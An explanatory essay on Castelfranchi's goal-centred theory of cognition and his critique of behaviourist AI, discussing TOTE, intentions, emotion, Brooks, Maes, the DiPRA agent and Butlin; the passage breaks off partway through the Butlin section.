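# Cristiano Castelfranchi on goals as the centre of cognition and the limits of behaviourist AI

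## What does Castelfranchi mean by a goal, and why does he put goals at the centre of the mind?

Cristiano Castelfranchi is an Italian cognitive scientist at the National Research Council in Rome. He began publishing on goals in the 1970s and has since applied the idea to emotion, trust, power, social norms, communication and artificial agents (programs that act with some independence). He describes his aim as the study of "autonomous goal-directed behavior as the root of all social phenomena". In *The Goals of Cognition*, a volume of essays in his honour, Paglieri, Tummolini and colleagues (2012) write that all this work is organised around the view that goals are the centre of cognition. His own essay at the end of the volume is titled "Goals, the true center of cognition".

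Castelfranchi draws on behaviourism and cognitivism, and criticises both. Behaviourism explains what an animal does by the stimuli it meets and the rewards that followed its earlier responses. Cognitivism, which displaced behaviourism in the second half of the twentieth century, explains behaviour by mental representations, such as beliefs and plans. Castelfranchi is a cognitivist, but he thinks his colleagues have focused too much on one kind of representation, knowledge. In *Purposiveness of Human Behavior* (2022), he tries to combine the two traditions in one theory. He takes his notion of a goal from a third source, cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things.

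### Set-points and the TOTE cycle

A thermostat is the usual example of cybernetic control. Someone sets it to 20 degrees. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and the device compares the reading with 20 and runs the heating until the two agree. The stored value of 20, called the set-point, describes how warm the room should become, which may differ from how warm it is. What the device does depends on both the reading and the set-point, so at 18 degrees the heating comes on if the set-point is 20 and stays off if it is 17.

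In 1960 the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram applied this pattern to human action and called it TOTE, for Test-Operate-Test-Exit. Their example was a person hammering a nail:

1. Test: the person compares an image of the nail driven fully in with the nail as it now looks. It sticks out.
2. Operate: because the two differ, the person strikes the nail.
3. Test: the person compares again. If the nail still sticks out, another blow follows.
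4. Exit: once image and nail match, the hammering stops.

Castelfranchi stresses that the cycle starts with the goal. The person compares the goal with the world and looks for an action only if they find a mismatch. A stimulus-response rule starts instead from a present condition and leads to an action. In *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, a talk at the ICAART conference on agents and artificial intelligence, Castelfranchi (2011) added that the same stimulus may or may not call for action, depending on whether it shows that the goal has been met.

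The fullest definition is in *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics* (Paglieri and Castelfranchi, 2006), which describes a goal as an internal representation, formed in advance, of a state of the world. This representation has both the potential and the function of steering an agent's behaviour towards bringing that state about. The word "potential" allows agents to have goals that are not currently steering their behaviour.

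### What a goal need not be

Castelfranchi spends a good deal of effort on clearing away associations that the word "goal" brings with it.

Many people use "goal" as another word for desire. For Castelfranchi, a desire is one kind of goal, usually pleasant to think about and arising within the agent. A duty comes from outside, often from someone else's command, and an agent can take it on as a goal without desiring it. He seems to have become firmer on this point over time. The 2006 slides still equate an active goal with a desire, but the 2011 talk lists that equation among the basic misunderstandings.

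An agent also doesn't need to put a goal into words. The philosopher Kathy Wilkes held that only language-using organisms can represent goals. Castelfranchi answers with the example of the nail, where the goal is a picture of how things should look. But he accepts that a goal about one's own mind, such as making oneself stick to a decision, probably does need language, and he reserves the word "will" for that case.

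An agent can also have a goal without feeling it. People feel needs as a present discomfort and desires as the anticipation of something pleasant, but many goals have no sensory content.

Finally, an agent can have a goal without pursuing it. Someone whose goal is a sunny day can only hope for one, and someone who sees that their goal is coming about anyway may choose not to interfere.

The person hoping for sun is not using that representation to regulate any behaviour, so why call it a goal? The word "potential" gives part of an answer. Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2008) gave a better one two years later in *More than control freaks*, a commentary on work by the philosopher Susan Hurley. In *The shared circuits model (SCM)*, Hurley had tried to show how imitation, deliberation and the understanding of other minds could grow out of mechanisms for controlling movement. Goals appear in her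 model only as targets for a comparison, like the 20 degrees in the thermostat. Paglieri and Castelfranchi objected that agents also use goals to judge situations as good or bad, and that goals give them reasons to act or to hold back. A model of the mind should therefore allow an agent to register a mismatch and do nothing about it, as the person looking at a grey sky does.

Their main argument was about where targets come from. A householder sets a thermostat's target. Evolution sets a few basic targets for an animal, such as food and company, but the animal arrives at most of the others itself, and a theory of control has to explain how. They proposed that an agent judges particular situations by its basic needs, so that food on the table is good and isolation is bad. The good situations become targets. A target that keeps satisfying the underlying need can in time acquire a value of its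 own. Agents also have several targets at once. An animal about to eat in the open has to weigh the food against the risk of predators, and a mechanism with a single target cannot represent that choice. They concluded that Hurley had explained how an agent decides on the means to an end but not how it decides on the end.

Hurley had died in 2007, and her colleagues Kiverstein and Clark answered the commentaries for her in *Bootstrapping the mind* (2008). They agreed that evaluation and motivation are central to intentional action and that her mechanisms do not naturally capture them. Their only reply, closer to a concession than a rebuttal, was that she had meant to supply one key ingredient, not the whole recipe. The criticism also applies to the cybernetic starting point of Castelfranchi's own theory. A thermostat runs through the TOTE cycle without having chosen its target or finding anything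 good or bad, so the cycle can be only part of what he thinks goals do in a mind.

### How a goal becomes an intention

Most goals never lead to action. Paglieri and Castelfranchi describe four stages through which a goal has to pass before it does, and at each stage the agent's beliefs can let it through or stop it. Castelfranchi's example is a person who intends to be in Naples tomorrow. (The aim and the train are his; the friend and the dentist are additions, to fill in the stages.)

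The first stage is activation. The traveller learns that an old friend will be in Naples tomorrow, and this belief activates the goal of being there. In the second stage, evaluation, she drops the goal if she believes that it is impossible, that she has already achieved it, or that it will come about without her. She doesn't need to believe that the trip is possible, as long as she doesn't believe that it is impossible. In the third stage, deliberation, she considers the cost and any conflict with her other goals. She has a dentist's appointment in Rome, but the friend leaves the day after tomorrow and the dentist can wait, so she chooses Naples. Finally, she checks whether she knows how to get there and whether the conditions are right. The trains are running and she believes that one will take her to Naples, so the goal is ready to drive action.

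The intention that results has two layers. Castelfranchi calls them the "intention that", which is the aim (to be in Naples tomorrow), and the "intention to do", which is the planned action (buy a ticket, go to the station, take the train). He holds that every intention has both. Paglieri and Castelfranchi write the condition for an intention about the future like this, where *p* is the aim and *A* the action:

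FDI(*p*) if and only if C-GOAL(*p*) and C-GOAL(*A*) and Bel(*A* is a means to *p*)

A person has a future-directed intention that *p* exactly when she has chosen *p* as a goal, has chosen to do *A*, and believes that doing *A* will bring *p* about. For an intention that she is carrying out now, the action must also have passed the final check. A person can therefore have an intention before acting on it. In February, Castelfranchi can intend to spend Easter on Capri and do nothing about it yet, although the decision already limits what else he can plan for Easter. Because an intention involves both an action and a goal, it can also fail in two ways, as he notes in *Intentions in the Light of Goals*. The traveller may miss her train, or she may catch it and still not reach Naples because it breaks down.

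This account differs from the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which many designers of artificial agents took from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Bratman treated intention as a basic state of mind alongside belief and desire. Paglieri and Castelfranchi call that view "atomic" and offer a "molecular" one, in which intentions are real but consist of goals and beliefs arranged in a certain way. Castelfranchi also separates goals from desires. In BDI an intention starts from a desire, but in his account it can start from a goal that isn't a desire, as when the traveller goes to Naples because her employer told her to.

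An advantage of the molecular view is that it explains where intentions come from, and Castelfranchi and Paglieri (2007) make this the central promise of *The role of beliefs in goal dynamics*, the journal version of the theory. They are less convincing on why intentions last. Bratman had pointed out that people do not reopen a decision every time a new option turns up, and any rival theory has to account for this persistence. Paglieri and Castelfranchi said in their 2006 slides that theirs could, but the same slides list commitment and the inertia of intentions as work still to do. In 2022 Castelfranchi includes commitment among eight marks of an intention, citing Bratman. He links commitment to the goal having been chosen, but does not show why choosing a goal should make it persist.

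### From a Ptolemaic to a Copernican picture

In the 2011 talk, Castelfranchi compared the usual view of the mind to Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the earth at the centre. In this "Ptolemaic" view, knowledge is at the centre, with perception, reasoning and communication around it, and researchers mostly ask how a mind acquires, stores and retrieves information. He proposed a "Copernican" alternative with goals at the centre and knowledge, emotion and social life around them. He then refined this slightly, saying that the true centre is goal-directed action, in which an agent changes the world to fit a goal. The honorary volume's *Introduction* quotes his shorter statement of the idea from a 2012 essay, "it's all about goals".

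Castelfranchi puts goals at the centre of the mind partly because he thinks intelligence serves them. He argues that intelligence consists in solving problems using mental representations, and that a problem exists only if someone wants things to be different.

Castelfranchi is more specific about knowledge, whose value, he argues, rises with the importance of the goal it serves and with how useful and necessary it is for that goal. People look for information in order to do something with it, so in his view novelty, reliability and easy retrieval do not make it valuable. Tomorrow's timetable for Naples is valuable to a traveller and nearly worthless to her neighbour who isn't going, though it is equally true and new to both. Castelfranchi does not say how to combine importance with usefulness, so the thesis gives no formula for calculating the value of knowledge.

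Social life depends on goals because notions such as cooperation, competition and conflict make no sense unless we know who wants what. Castelfranchi uses trust as an example. Suppose Anna trusts Bruno and Bruno trusts Carla. We can't tell whether Anna has grounds to trust Carla if we know only who trusts whom. She does if she trusts Bruno as a judge of surgeons and he trusts Carla as a surgeon, but not if she trusts him only to feed her cat. This is probably Castelfranchi's best argument, because leaving out the goal here leads to wrong inferences.

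### Emotion, and Reisenzein's objection

Emotions are the last part of the mind that Castelfranchi arranges around goals. In the belief-desire theory of emotion, which he shares with the psychologist Rainer Reisenzein, a person is happy about an event if she wanted it and comes to believe that it has happened. In *The cognitive-motivational compound of emotional experience*, Castelfranchi and Miceli (2009) go further and hold that the belief and the desire are parts of the emotion, fused with a pleasant or unpleasant feeling into a single experience.

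Reisenzein (2012), in *What is an Emotion in the Belief-Desire Theory of Emotion?*, argues that the emotion is the feeling alone, and that the belief and desire only cause it. He has three objections to the view that they are parts of it. First, suppose Oscar is sad that he was not invited to a party. He believes he was not invited and desires to be invited. If both states were parts of his sadness, it would be about two contradictory things, but it is plainly about one. Second, a desire normally ends once a person notices that it has been fulfilled, which may take a fraction of a second. Joy lasts longer, so it would outlast one of its supposed parts. Third, Reisenzein doubts that such fused states exist, because he does not find them in his own experience and psychologists have studied this kind of fusion almost entirely in perception.

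In reply to the first objection, Miceli said that Oscar may really be sad that his desire was frustrated. Reisenzein answered that Oscar is sad first of all about the party, and that the same contradiction would arise again for the new object. Reisenzein's position seems stronger than Miceli's here. The argument from time is weaker, because Reisenzein allowed that the mind might delete a satisfied desire slowly enough for joy to run its course, and he knew of no firm data either way. He also offered a compromise, in which the emotion consists of the feeling and the belief that triggered it, and the desire is a cause of the emotion but not part of it.

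The outcome matters little for the Copernican picture. Even if Reisenzein is right that a goal is not an ingredient of joy, joy would still require one. Philosophers continue to build on the shared part of the theory. Bonard's *The Belief–Desire Appraisal Theory of Emotion* again explains emotions mainly by pairs of beliefs and desires.

### Central, or only indispensable?

These arguments show that an account of knowledge, social life or emotion is incomplete if it omits goals. The claim that goals are central is stronger, and Castelfranchi's own work on intention raises a problem for it. Paglieri and Castelfranchi postulate that a cognitive agent cannot activate, choose, plan for or pursue any goal without beliefs to support it. So although knowledge depends on goals for its value, goals also depend on knowledge at every stage. A defender of the Ptolemaic picture could accept everything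 Castelfranchi says about timetables and reply that the traveller could not have achieved the goal without one.

Another problem with the claim that knowledge is for goals is that "for" can refer to a function as well as a goal. Eyesight is for finding food and avoiding predators in the sense that natural selection favoured animals that could see. Castelfranchi would call these benefits functions of eyesight, meaning effects that help to preserve a trait whether or not the animal represents them, and he insists that functions are not goals. Some knowledge is for goals in the strict sense, as when the traveller looks up a train. But people also learn a great deal that they never set out to learn. One could say they have a standing goal of being well informed, but if every use of the mind counts as serving some goal, the claim cannot turn out to be false.

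Castelfranchi can fairly claim that goals come first only in explaining why an agent finds things out, reasons or cooperates at all. Beliefs about trains, for example, do not by themselves give anyone a reason to go to Naples. Explaining how the agent does these things takes both goals and beliefs, and he does not rank either above the other in the 2011 talk.

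## Why does he think that reacting to stimuli and learning from reward are not enough?

Castelfranchi's criticism of behaviourism starts from the difference between goals and functions. In *For a science of layered mechanisms*, Castelfranchi (2014) explains this difference with the example of eating. Food supplies the body with proteins, carbohydrates and vitamins, but scientists discovered this only recently, and very few people eat to get them. People eat because they are hungry, because they enjoy it or out of habit. If a woman eats to end her hunger, ending it is her goal. Nourishment is a function of her eating, because it helped her ancestors to survive and so helped to preserve the behaviour.

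Useful behaviour alone therefore does not show that an agent has a goal. Evolution, learning or a designer may have fitted an agent's responses to its surroundings so well that they reliably serve some end, even though the agent represents none. In his 2011 talk, Castelfranchi described agents that only respond to stimuli as goal-oriented but not goal-directed. He used "action" only for what an agent does under the control of its own goal, and called the rest mere "behavior". In his view, a theory built only from stimuli and past rewards can explain behaviour in this sense but not action.

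A function begins when some effect of a behaviour happens to make the behaviour more likely to recur. From then on, the behaviour exists partly because of that effect. Since nobody has to represent a function, people's goals can conflict with it. For example, a couple may use contraception when they have sex, and a defence lawyer may privately want the court to convict her client. Castelfranchi admits that nobody has found a definition that covers both goals and functions, or explained in general how they interact. Researchers define communication among insects by its function and communication among people by the speaker's intention, so he thinks they have no single theory of communication.

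### Reading intentions into behaviour

Castelfranchi thinks behaviourists recognise too few goals, but he also criticises other psychologists for seeing too many. In the 2022 paper, he complains that psychologists often attribute any clearly purposeful behaviour to a conscious or unconscious intention. He had already written about this mistake in 1999, in an Italian paper whose title means "the psychologist's fallacy".

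Sometimes a supposed goal only describes how a system works. Engineers design a heating system to waste as little fuel as possible, but the system has a set-point for temperature and none for fuel. Castelfranchi calls saving fuel a "pseudo-goal" of the system, and he thinks people have pseudo-goals too. People want love, power or esteem, and they often choose the option with the greatest expected value just because that is how their mechanism for choosing among these goals works. They also remove contradictions from their beliefs, mostly without intending to be consistent.

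Castelfranchi also rejects the hedonist view that everyone ultimately acts for pleasure. Many goals, such as unpleasant duties, give no pleasure when people achieve them. Cybernetic devices pursue goals without feeling anything. Pleasure also seems to come before goal-directed action, both in evolution and in a child's development. He concludes that pleasure is mainly a learning signal that marks an outcome as worth pursuing. The goal is then normally the outcome itself rather than the pleasure.

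The argument from machines is weak, because hedonism is a claim about people and a thermostat shows only that some goal pursuit needs no pleasure. But the idea of a learning signal is useful to Castelfranchi because it lets him accept that reward shapes behaviour and still deny that reward is people's goal.

### Three drivers at a red light

Castelfranchi mentions a driver who stops automatically at a red light, a driver who brakes and expects the car to slow, and an ambulance that comes up behind. These cases can be combined to compare three mechanisms. (The brake failure and the step-by-step working are additions.)

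The first driver has a bare condition-action rule:

red light → press the brake

When the light turns red, the rule's condition is met and the driver presses the brake pedal. Suppose the brakes fail. The rule contains nothing about slowing, so it doesn't register the failure, and the driver keeps pressing the pedal because the light is still red. A crash might weaken the rule for the future, but that wouldn't help the driver now. If an ambulance comes up behind, the driver brakes as usual, because the siren is not part of the condition. A designer could add rules for both emergencies, but would have to foresee each one and decide in advance which rule takes priority when the light and the siren require different actions.

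The second driver has an anticipatory classifier. ("Classifier" is a computer scientist's term for a condition-action rule.)

red light → press the brake + expect the car to slow

The light still triggers the action, but the driver now also expects to feel the car slow, and the rule grows stronger when it does. If the brakes fail, the driver detects the failure at once, before any crash, but the classifier has no step for finding another way to stop. With the ambulance behind, the driver brakes and the car slows as expected, so the rule grows stronger even though the ambulance is now stuck. The driver expects only that the car will slow, so the confirmed expectation cannot show that stopping was a mistake.

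The third driver is goal-directed:

goal (car stopped at the line) compared with world (car moving) → search for an action

This is the TOTE cycle, and here the search leads the driver to press the brake. If the brakes fail, the next comparison shows that the car is still moving, so the driver tries the handbrake or a lower gear. The ambulance gives the driver a second goal, letting it through, to weigh against obeying the light. If the junction is clear, the driver may edge over the line. Castelfranchi uses the ambulance as an example of when an automatic reaction no longer works and a person has to form an intention and make a real decision.

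This flexibility requires more than a goal. A thermostat has a goal in the cybernetic sense, but it keeps calling for heat when the boiler breaks, much as the first driver keeps pressing the pedal. Coping with the brake failure also requires knowing other ways to stop a car, and coping with the ambulance requires several goals and a way to choose among them. The goal guides the search for other means because it stays the same while the means change.

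### Prediction without a mechanism

In ordinary traffic the three drivers behave alike. Someone with a record of a million ordinary stops could predict the next one very well and still not know which mechanism produced it, or what the driver would do if the brakes failed. Castelfranchi does not use the red light in this way, but it illustrates his main argument in *For a science of layered mechanisms*. He argues that scientists can use laws and correlations to describe and predict behaviour, but they need a model of the mechanism that produces it to explain it.

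One of his examples is a person obeying a norm, who may understand it and decide to follow it, conform from habit, or fear punishment. The behaviour can be identical in all three cases. He doubts that neuroscientists could tell them apart by finding which brain area is active, and he compares that kind of work to map-making. He makes a similar point about experiments in which the hormone oxytocin led people to act more trustingly in a game. He finds the data interesting, but trust consists of evaluations, expectations and a decision to rely on someone, and the experiments do not show how the hormone affects each of these. He proposes writing computer models of the mental processes and running them to see whether they produce the behaviour.

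Castelfranchi qualifies the claim about laws when he discusses gravity. He says that Newton's law describes attraction but gives no mechanism for it, yet he grants that the law explains, at a higher level, why pears fall from trees. A law can therefore explain something and still need explaining itself. His argument is stronger for people than for falling objects, because two people with different goals can behave the same way for years and then diverge when circumstances change.

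At the end of the 2014 paper, Castelfranchi expected computers to make major scientific discoveries with "Big Data", but feared that researchers would settle for predicting without understanding. Castelfranchi (1998), in *Through the Minds of the Agents*, also classed "simple neural-net agents" with reactive agents as "sub-cognitive", meaning that no explicit beliefs or explicit representation of a purpose regulate what they do. He later gave a lecture on AI that La Forgia and Orlandi (2021), in *Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, date to 22 February 2021. According to the student notes *Lesson 1_Castelfranchi*, he said that artificial agents must be able to explain the reasons and motives for what they do, and that showing people their algorithm is no substitute.

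None of these works discusses language models, and a remark about the simple neural networks of 1998 is not a judgement of language models. Patrick Butlin does discuss machine learning in a paper on functions and goals, published in the same 2022 issue of the *Croatian Journal of Philosophy* as Castelfranchi's paper.

### Expecting a reward without aiming at it

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner studied learning in which an animal's own action brings the reward. A hungry rat presses a lever, food arrives, and the rat presses more often. Psychologists call this operant or instrumental conditioning, and the rat seems to use the lever as an instrument for getting food. A bare rule (lever → press) doesn't explain why it seems that way. Castelfranchi argues that instrumental conditioning works through anticipatory classifiers. The rat's rule would then be lever → press + expectation of food. When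 the food comes, it confirms the expectation, and the confirmation strengthens the rule. On this account, the rat represents the result in advance, which is why its behaviour looks intentional.

Castelfranchi nevertheless denies that the expected food is a goal, because the rat does not start from the idea of food and look for a way to get it. The lever triggers the pressing, and the expectation serves only to reinforce the rule if the food arrives. He calls such expectations "proto-goals". They resemble goals, and he thinks it reasonable to suppose that they were the first way animals represented the results of their actions.

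The distinction also applies to people acting on a goal, since they usually expect more from an action than they aim at. In the 2011 talk, Castelfranchi counted expected results as motivating only if they are necessary and sufficient for the decision to act. A woman who decides not to cheat a friend can expect to avoid feeling guilty. He argues that she usually refrains because she wants to be fair, although avoiding guilt may still reinforce her honesty. One could test this by imagining a pill that prevents guilt (not his example). If her goal were to avoid guilt, she could take the pill and cheat, but the pill would not help her to be fair.

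Whether an act is altruistic depends on the same distinction. Someone who helps a neighbour may foresee gratitude, but the help is still altruistic if the neighbour's welfare motivates it. Castelfranchi points out that a scan showing activity in a brain area linked to anticipation would not show whether the help was altruistic, because people anticipate both the results they aim at and the ones they merely expect. He thinks neuroscientists still have to find a basis for the distinction in the brain.

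### The neurotic who does not calculate

Castelfranchi uses this distinction to explain why neurotic behaviour persists. A man with social anxiety may avoid company for years although he wants friends. One explanation is that the avoidance has a "secondary advantage", such as relief from anxiety, and that he unconsciously prefers this benefit to getting better. Castelfranchi accepts that this benefit helps to keep the behaviour going, but not that the man has weighed it against anything. He asks sceptically whether neurotics are "perfectly crypto-rational decision makers".

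In Castelfranchi's account, the man has an anticipatory classifier, a rule that in this case makes an invitation trigger both a refusal and an expectation of relief. When the relief comes, it strengthens the rule, so the next invitation triggers a refusal more readily. But the man also has the goal of seeing people and may sincerely intend to accept. The conditioned response competes with this intention and can override it. He then feels that he has acted against his own will, and he may invent reasons afterwards. Castelfranchi wonders whether the same conflict explains *akrasia*, the philosophers' term for acting against one's own better judgement, though he adds that he is not a clinical psychologist.

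This explains the feeling of being out of control better than a hidden calculation would. But Castelfranchi offers no clinical evidence for it, and on either account the man will keep refusing as long as it brings relief. The man's response to treatment might show which account is right, although Castelfranchi does not propose this test. If he is unconsciously weighing benefits, he should change soon after someone shows him an easier way to get the same relief, whereas if a classifier is responsible, he should change only slowly, as repeated experience weakens the link between refusing and feeling better.

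### Combining the two schools

The account of neurosis borrows its central mechanism from behaviourism, and Castelfranchi has long argued for such borrowing. In *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*, Castelfranchi (1997) wrote that AI and cognitive science were moving towards a synthesis that would reconcile "reactivity and mental representations". *Through the Minds of the Agents*, published a year later, is a reply to the sociologist Michael Macy, who had argued that cooperation comes from the lessons of the past and not from thinking about the future. Castelfranchi agreed that even unforeseen consequences affect how likely people are to repeat an action. But he thought that in people these consequences act on the beliefs and goals behind the action. He therefore called for models of reinforcement learning that operate on beliefs and goals as well as on simple rules.

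He described this process in five steps and gave littering as one of his examples. With the details filled in, it might go like this:

1. A man wants to get rid of a wrapper. He believes that everyone drops litter in this street, so he drops it.
2. The wrapper makes the street dirtier, which he did not intend.
3. The dirty street strengthens his belief that everyone drops litter there.
4. The stronger belief makes him more likely to do it again.
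5. He now litters partly because of the effect of his earlier littering, so the dirty street has become a function of his behaviour.

Functions in this sense need not benefit anyone. Some theorists would confine them to habits, but Castelfranchi insists that they also work through deliberate action. The man with the wrapper, for example, may have thought about what he was doing. *The theory of social functions* (2001) develops the idea at greater length.

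In the 2022 paper, Castelfranchi wants to "integrate" behaviourism and cognitivism. One connection he makes is that people carry out their intentions through automatic routines. Someone who intends to open a door does not separately intend to bend her fingers, pull and move her feet. Another is that deliberate acts can become habits, as when a learner driver at first decides to stop at each red light but later stops without thinking.

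Finally, reinforcement strengthens beliefs and goals as well as responses. A man walking to his office assumes, without thinking about it, that the floor will hold him, and every successful step strengthens that assumption. Castelfranchi finds the same effect in Pascal's advice that people who cannot bring themselves to believe something should act as if they believed it until they do. Cognitive-behavioural therapists similarly tell patients to act on a new belief even while it feels false. Success also makes a goal seem more attainable and strengthens people's attachment to their values.

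Castelfranchi calls the 2022 paper a work in progress, and it only outlines the integration. For example, he does not explain how someone driving automatically notices that the siren requires a decision. By the standard he set in 2014, he would need a working model of that step to claim he had explained it.

In a note to his reply to Macy, he conceded that beliefs and goals could be regarded as a complex and flexible kind of condition-action rule, with a set of beliefs as the condition and a set of activated goals as the action. But he argued that researchers who want to understand cooperation still have to analyse the beliefs and goals themselves. If so, his criticism applies only to models whose rules leave out goals, and a sufficiently complex system of rules could avoid it if some of its parts worked as goals.

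## Does purposive behaviour need an explicit goal representation?

If beliefs and goals can be regarded as parts of a complex rule, as Castelfranchi conceded, it becomes harder to say what a goal-directed agent has that a reactive one lacks. Even the thermostat fits two descriptions. It compares the room with a stored goal of 20 degrees, or it follows a rule: if the temperature is below 20, turn on the heating. The behaviour is the same either way, so the answer depends on what makes a goal "explicit". The word has at least three meanings here:

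- The agent has the goal written in symbols, such as a sentence or a line of code.
- The agent has the goal encoded in some format, perhaps an image or a number, and the encoding regulates what the agent does.
- An observer ascribes the goal to the agent because doing so makes its behaviour easier to predict.

Castelfranchi thinks action can be purposive without symbols. In *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, he allows a goal to be a sensorimotor image, such as a picture of a nail driven fully in.

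Being able to ascribe a goal to a system is not enough to show that the system has one. Chiara Brozzo (2022), in *Ascribing Proto-Intentions*, points out that a mechanical arm can move towards picking up a teacup without any mental state representing that outcome. An observer could still ascribe the goal to the arm. If that were enough, every goal-oriented device would have goals, and Castelfranchi's distinction between goals and functions would disappear.

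His claim is therefore about encodings that regulate behaviour. One way to look for such an encoding, though not his own test, is to change a single stored item and see whether the agent's behaviour reorganises around the new value. Suppose one dial sets the target temperature for a house's heating, shutters and fan. Turning it from 20 to 17 changes what all three do. If the builder had instead written 20 separately into each device's rules, there would be no single item to change. The two houses might behave identically on an ordinary day, but only the first has one goal that several actions serve.

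### Robots without a central model

The best-known case against representation comes from the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks. Robots of his day usually had one part that built a model of the world and another that used it to plan. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) proposed dividing the robot instead into parallel activities, each linking sensing directly to movement. In a simple robot, one activity might turn it away from obstacles while another makes it wander. Brooks reported that his group had built a series of mobile robots this way, and that they worked unsupervised in ordinary offices.

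The robots are good evidence that an agent can cope with a real building without a central model of it, but weaker evidence that it can do without goals. Castelfranchi could reply that a wandering robot is goal-oriented, because its designer chose the layers for their useful effects, but that it does not pursue a goal. He could also point to *New Approaches to Robotics*, where Brooks wrote that recent work in this style had used representations, expectations, plans and goals, though not in the traditional way. Brooks therefore opposed a particular kind of representation, which Castelfranchi does not insist on.

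Brooks's challenge still has some force, because it puts the burden of proof on anyone who adds a goal to the explanation. If a few layers of direct responses account for everything a robot does, adding a goal explains nothing more. Castelfranchi needs cases that direct responses don't cover, such as the driver whose brakes fail.

### Goals without a planner

Pattie Maes, also at MIT, raised a different kind of objection, summed up in the title of her 1990 paper *Situated agents can have goals*. A situated agent acts in constant contact with its surroundings instead of working from a stored plan. *How to Do the Right Thing* (Maes, 1989) treats an agent as a collection of "competence modules" that excite and inhibit one another. The designer specifies the conditions each module needs and the effects it should have. Each module also has an activation level, which indicates how relevant it is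 at the moment.

In an invented example, a robot has the goal of filling a cup. The goal sends activation to the module for pouring, because pouring fills cups. The robot must be holding the kettle to pour, so the pouring module passes activation to the module for picking it up. If the kettle is within reach, that module can act at once. The robot picks up the kettle and pours, although no part of it has drawn up a plan. Maes wrote that her algorithm was as fast and robust as a reactive system but allowed some prediction and planning.

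This is a strong objection to the view that pursuing a goal requires deliberation. But Maes's networks contain goals, so it does not show that an agent can do without them. If someone replaced the goal of a full cup with the goal of an empty kettle, activation would flow differently and the robot would do something else. Castelfranchi has in effect accepted her design as part of his own. In the 2022 paper, he describes a continuum from intentions down to automatic routines and says its lower part resembles Maes's networks while the upper part is closer to the BDI model.

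He would add that a goal in such a network is not yet an intention, since the agent has not evaluated it or committed to it. His colleague Giovanni Pezzulo goes further, arguing in *DiPRA* (2009) that Maes's networks did well in limited applications but could not support sophisticated reasoning or scale up to open-ended environments.

### The thief in the house

Pezzulo and Castelfranchi's alternative was to build an agent with both layers. With Calvi, they introduced the Distributed Practical Reasoning Architecture (DiPRA) in their 2007 paper *DiPRA*. Each belief, goal, plan and action is a small program with its own level of activation. A component called the Reasoner adds up the support that beliefs give to goals and plans. The most active goal becomes the intention, and the agent adopts the most active plan for achieving it.

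The chosen goal and plan then reinforce themselves, so a slight change in the agent's beliefs doesn't displace them. This provides a mechanism by which intentions persist, something Castelfranchi's theoretical papers leave largely unexplained. The mechanism is modest, because the designer simply sets the strength of the reinforcement.

The researchers tested DiPRA as a thief in a simulated house with five rooms and seven doors that opened and closed at random. The thief had to find a valuable object without being caught by a guard, who moved at the same speed and headed straight for the thief on seeing it. Once, the thief intended to search the living room but found the door closed. It kept the intention and planned a route through two other doors. When one of those was closed too, it gave up on the living room and formed the intention to search the kitchen.

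DiPRA succeeded in 81% of 100 runs. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, succeeded in 56%, even though it had information about the whole house, including where the valuable was. A conventional BDI agent succeeded in 43%, and a random agent in 12%. Pezzulo's 2009 paper gives the same four percentages for a house with two floors and 19 rooms, so it is safer to treat the two reports as one result than as a replication.

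These figures support the DiPRA design, but they don't show that purposive behaviour needs goals. The BDI agent had the same goals, plans and beliefs as DiPRA and did about half as well. A* also had a target. Only the random agent had no goal, and it had no sensible responses either. A fair test of Castelfranchi's claim would need a well-designed reactive thief, or one of Maes's networks, and neither paper includes one.

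The 2009 paper adds a second comparison, with a simpler thief that had the same two goals, collecting the valuable and escaping the guard, but no plans. Over 100 simulations, the full version stole more often and more quickly, although its reasoning used part of a fixed supply of computing power. The simpler thief forgot the guard once he was out of sight, so it could keep trying the same guarded route. It also wavered between its goals. Since both thieves had goals, this experiment shows the value of planning, memory and commitment.

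DiPRA also doesn't test the idea that goals are sensorimotor images. Its lower layer is mostly small neural networks that issue movements and predict what the thief will sense next. The thief can run them without moving, and if it gets through a door in this simulation, it forms the belief that the door is open. On this view, much of thinking is controlling imagined actions. But Pezzulo wrote the goals and plans by hand, as symbolic logical conditions such as "room 11 is close", so the thief's goals, unlike its beliefs, did not grow out of its movements.

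### When the reward loses its appeal

Experiments on rats provide better evidence that a represented result can guide an agent. In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published experiments on the devaluation of a reward. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind free. They then made some rats ill after they ate the pellets they had worked for, and others ill after they ate the free ones, so each group came to dislike one kind. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again but delivered no pellets.

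The rats pressed less if they now disliked the pellets they had worked for. Illness alone cannot explain this, because both groups had been ill. Nor could the rats have learned during the test that pressing brought unpleasant food, because it brought no food at all. They seem to have learned separately that pressing produced these pellets and that the pellets were no longer worth having, and then combined the two. Adams later found that rats with much longer training kept pressing even after the food had lost its appeal.

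A bare rule (lever → press) cannot explain the first result. The rats became ill after eating, away from the lever, so the illness would not have weakened the rule. An anticipatory classifier, at least as Castelfranchi describes it, cannot explain the result either. Its expectation of food has no effect until the rat has pressed, so a dislike of the food could not make the rat press less.

The experiments therefore count against Castelfranchi's account of instrumental conditioning, at least for moderately trained rats. He does not discuss them in the 2022 paper, but he could amend his account so that the rule fires only if the expected result is currently attractive. The expectation would then have part of the function he reserves for goals. The same experiments support his larger claim, since they suggest that even a rat, which has no language, can act because of a result it represents.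 The behaviour of the heavily trained rats also fits his view that goal-guided actions can become automatic routines.

### Butlin on learning from consequences

Patrick Butlin, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that whether something is an agent depends on how it came to behave as it does. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) compares two ways of training a machine. In supervised learning, the machine receives examples with the correct answers. AlexNet, an influential image classifier, learned this way to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. In reinforcement learning, the machine receives only a score for what it does, and its actions affect the situation it faces next. DQN learned this way to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the changing score.

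Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that behaviour is action if learning has connected it to an internal state because of what that state indicates. For example, a bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are present, and the bird learns to peck in response to that state, so its pecking is action. Butlin objects that AlexNet's behaviour would also count as action. The network develops a pattern of activity for pandas and learns to output "panda" when the pattern occurs, yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

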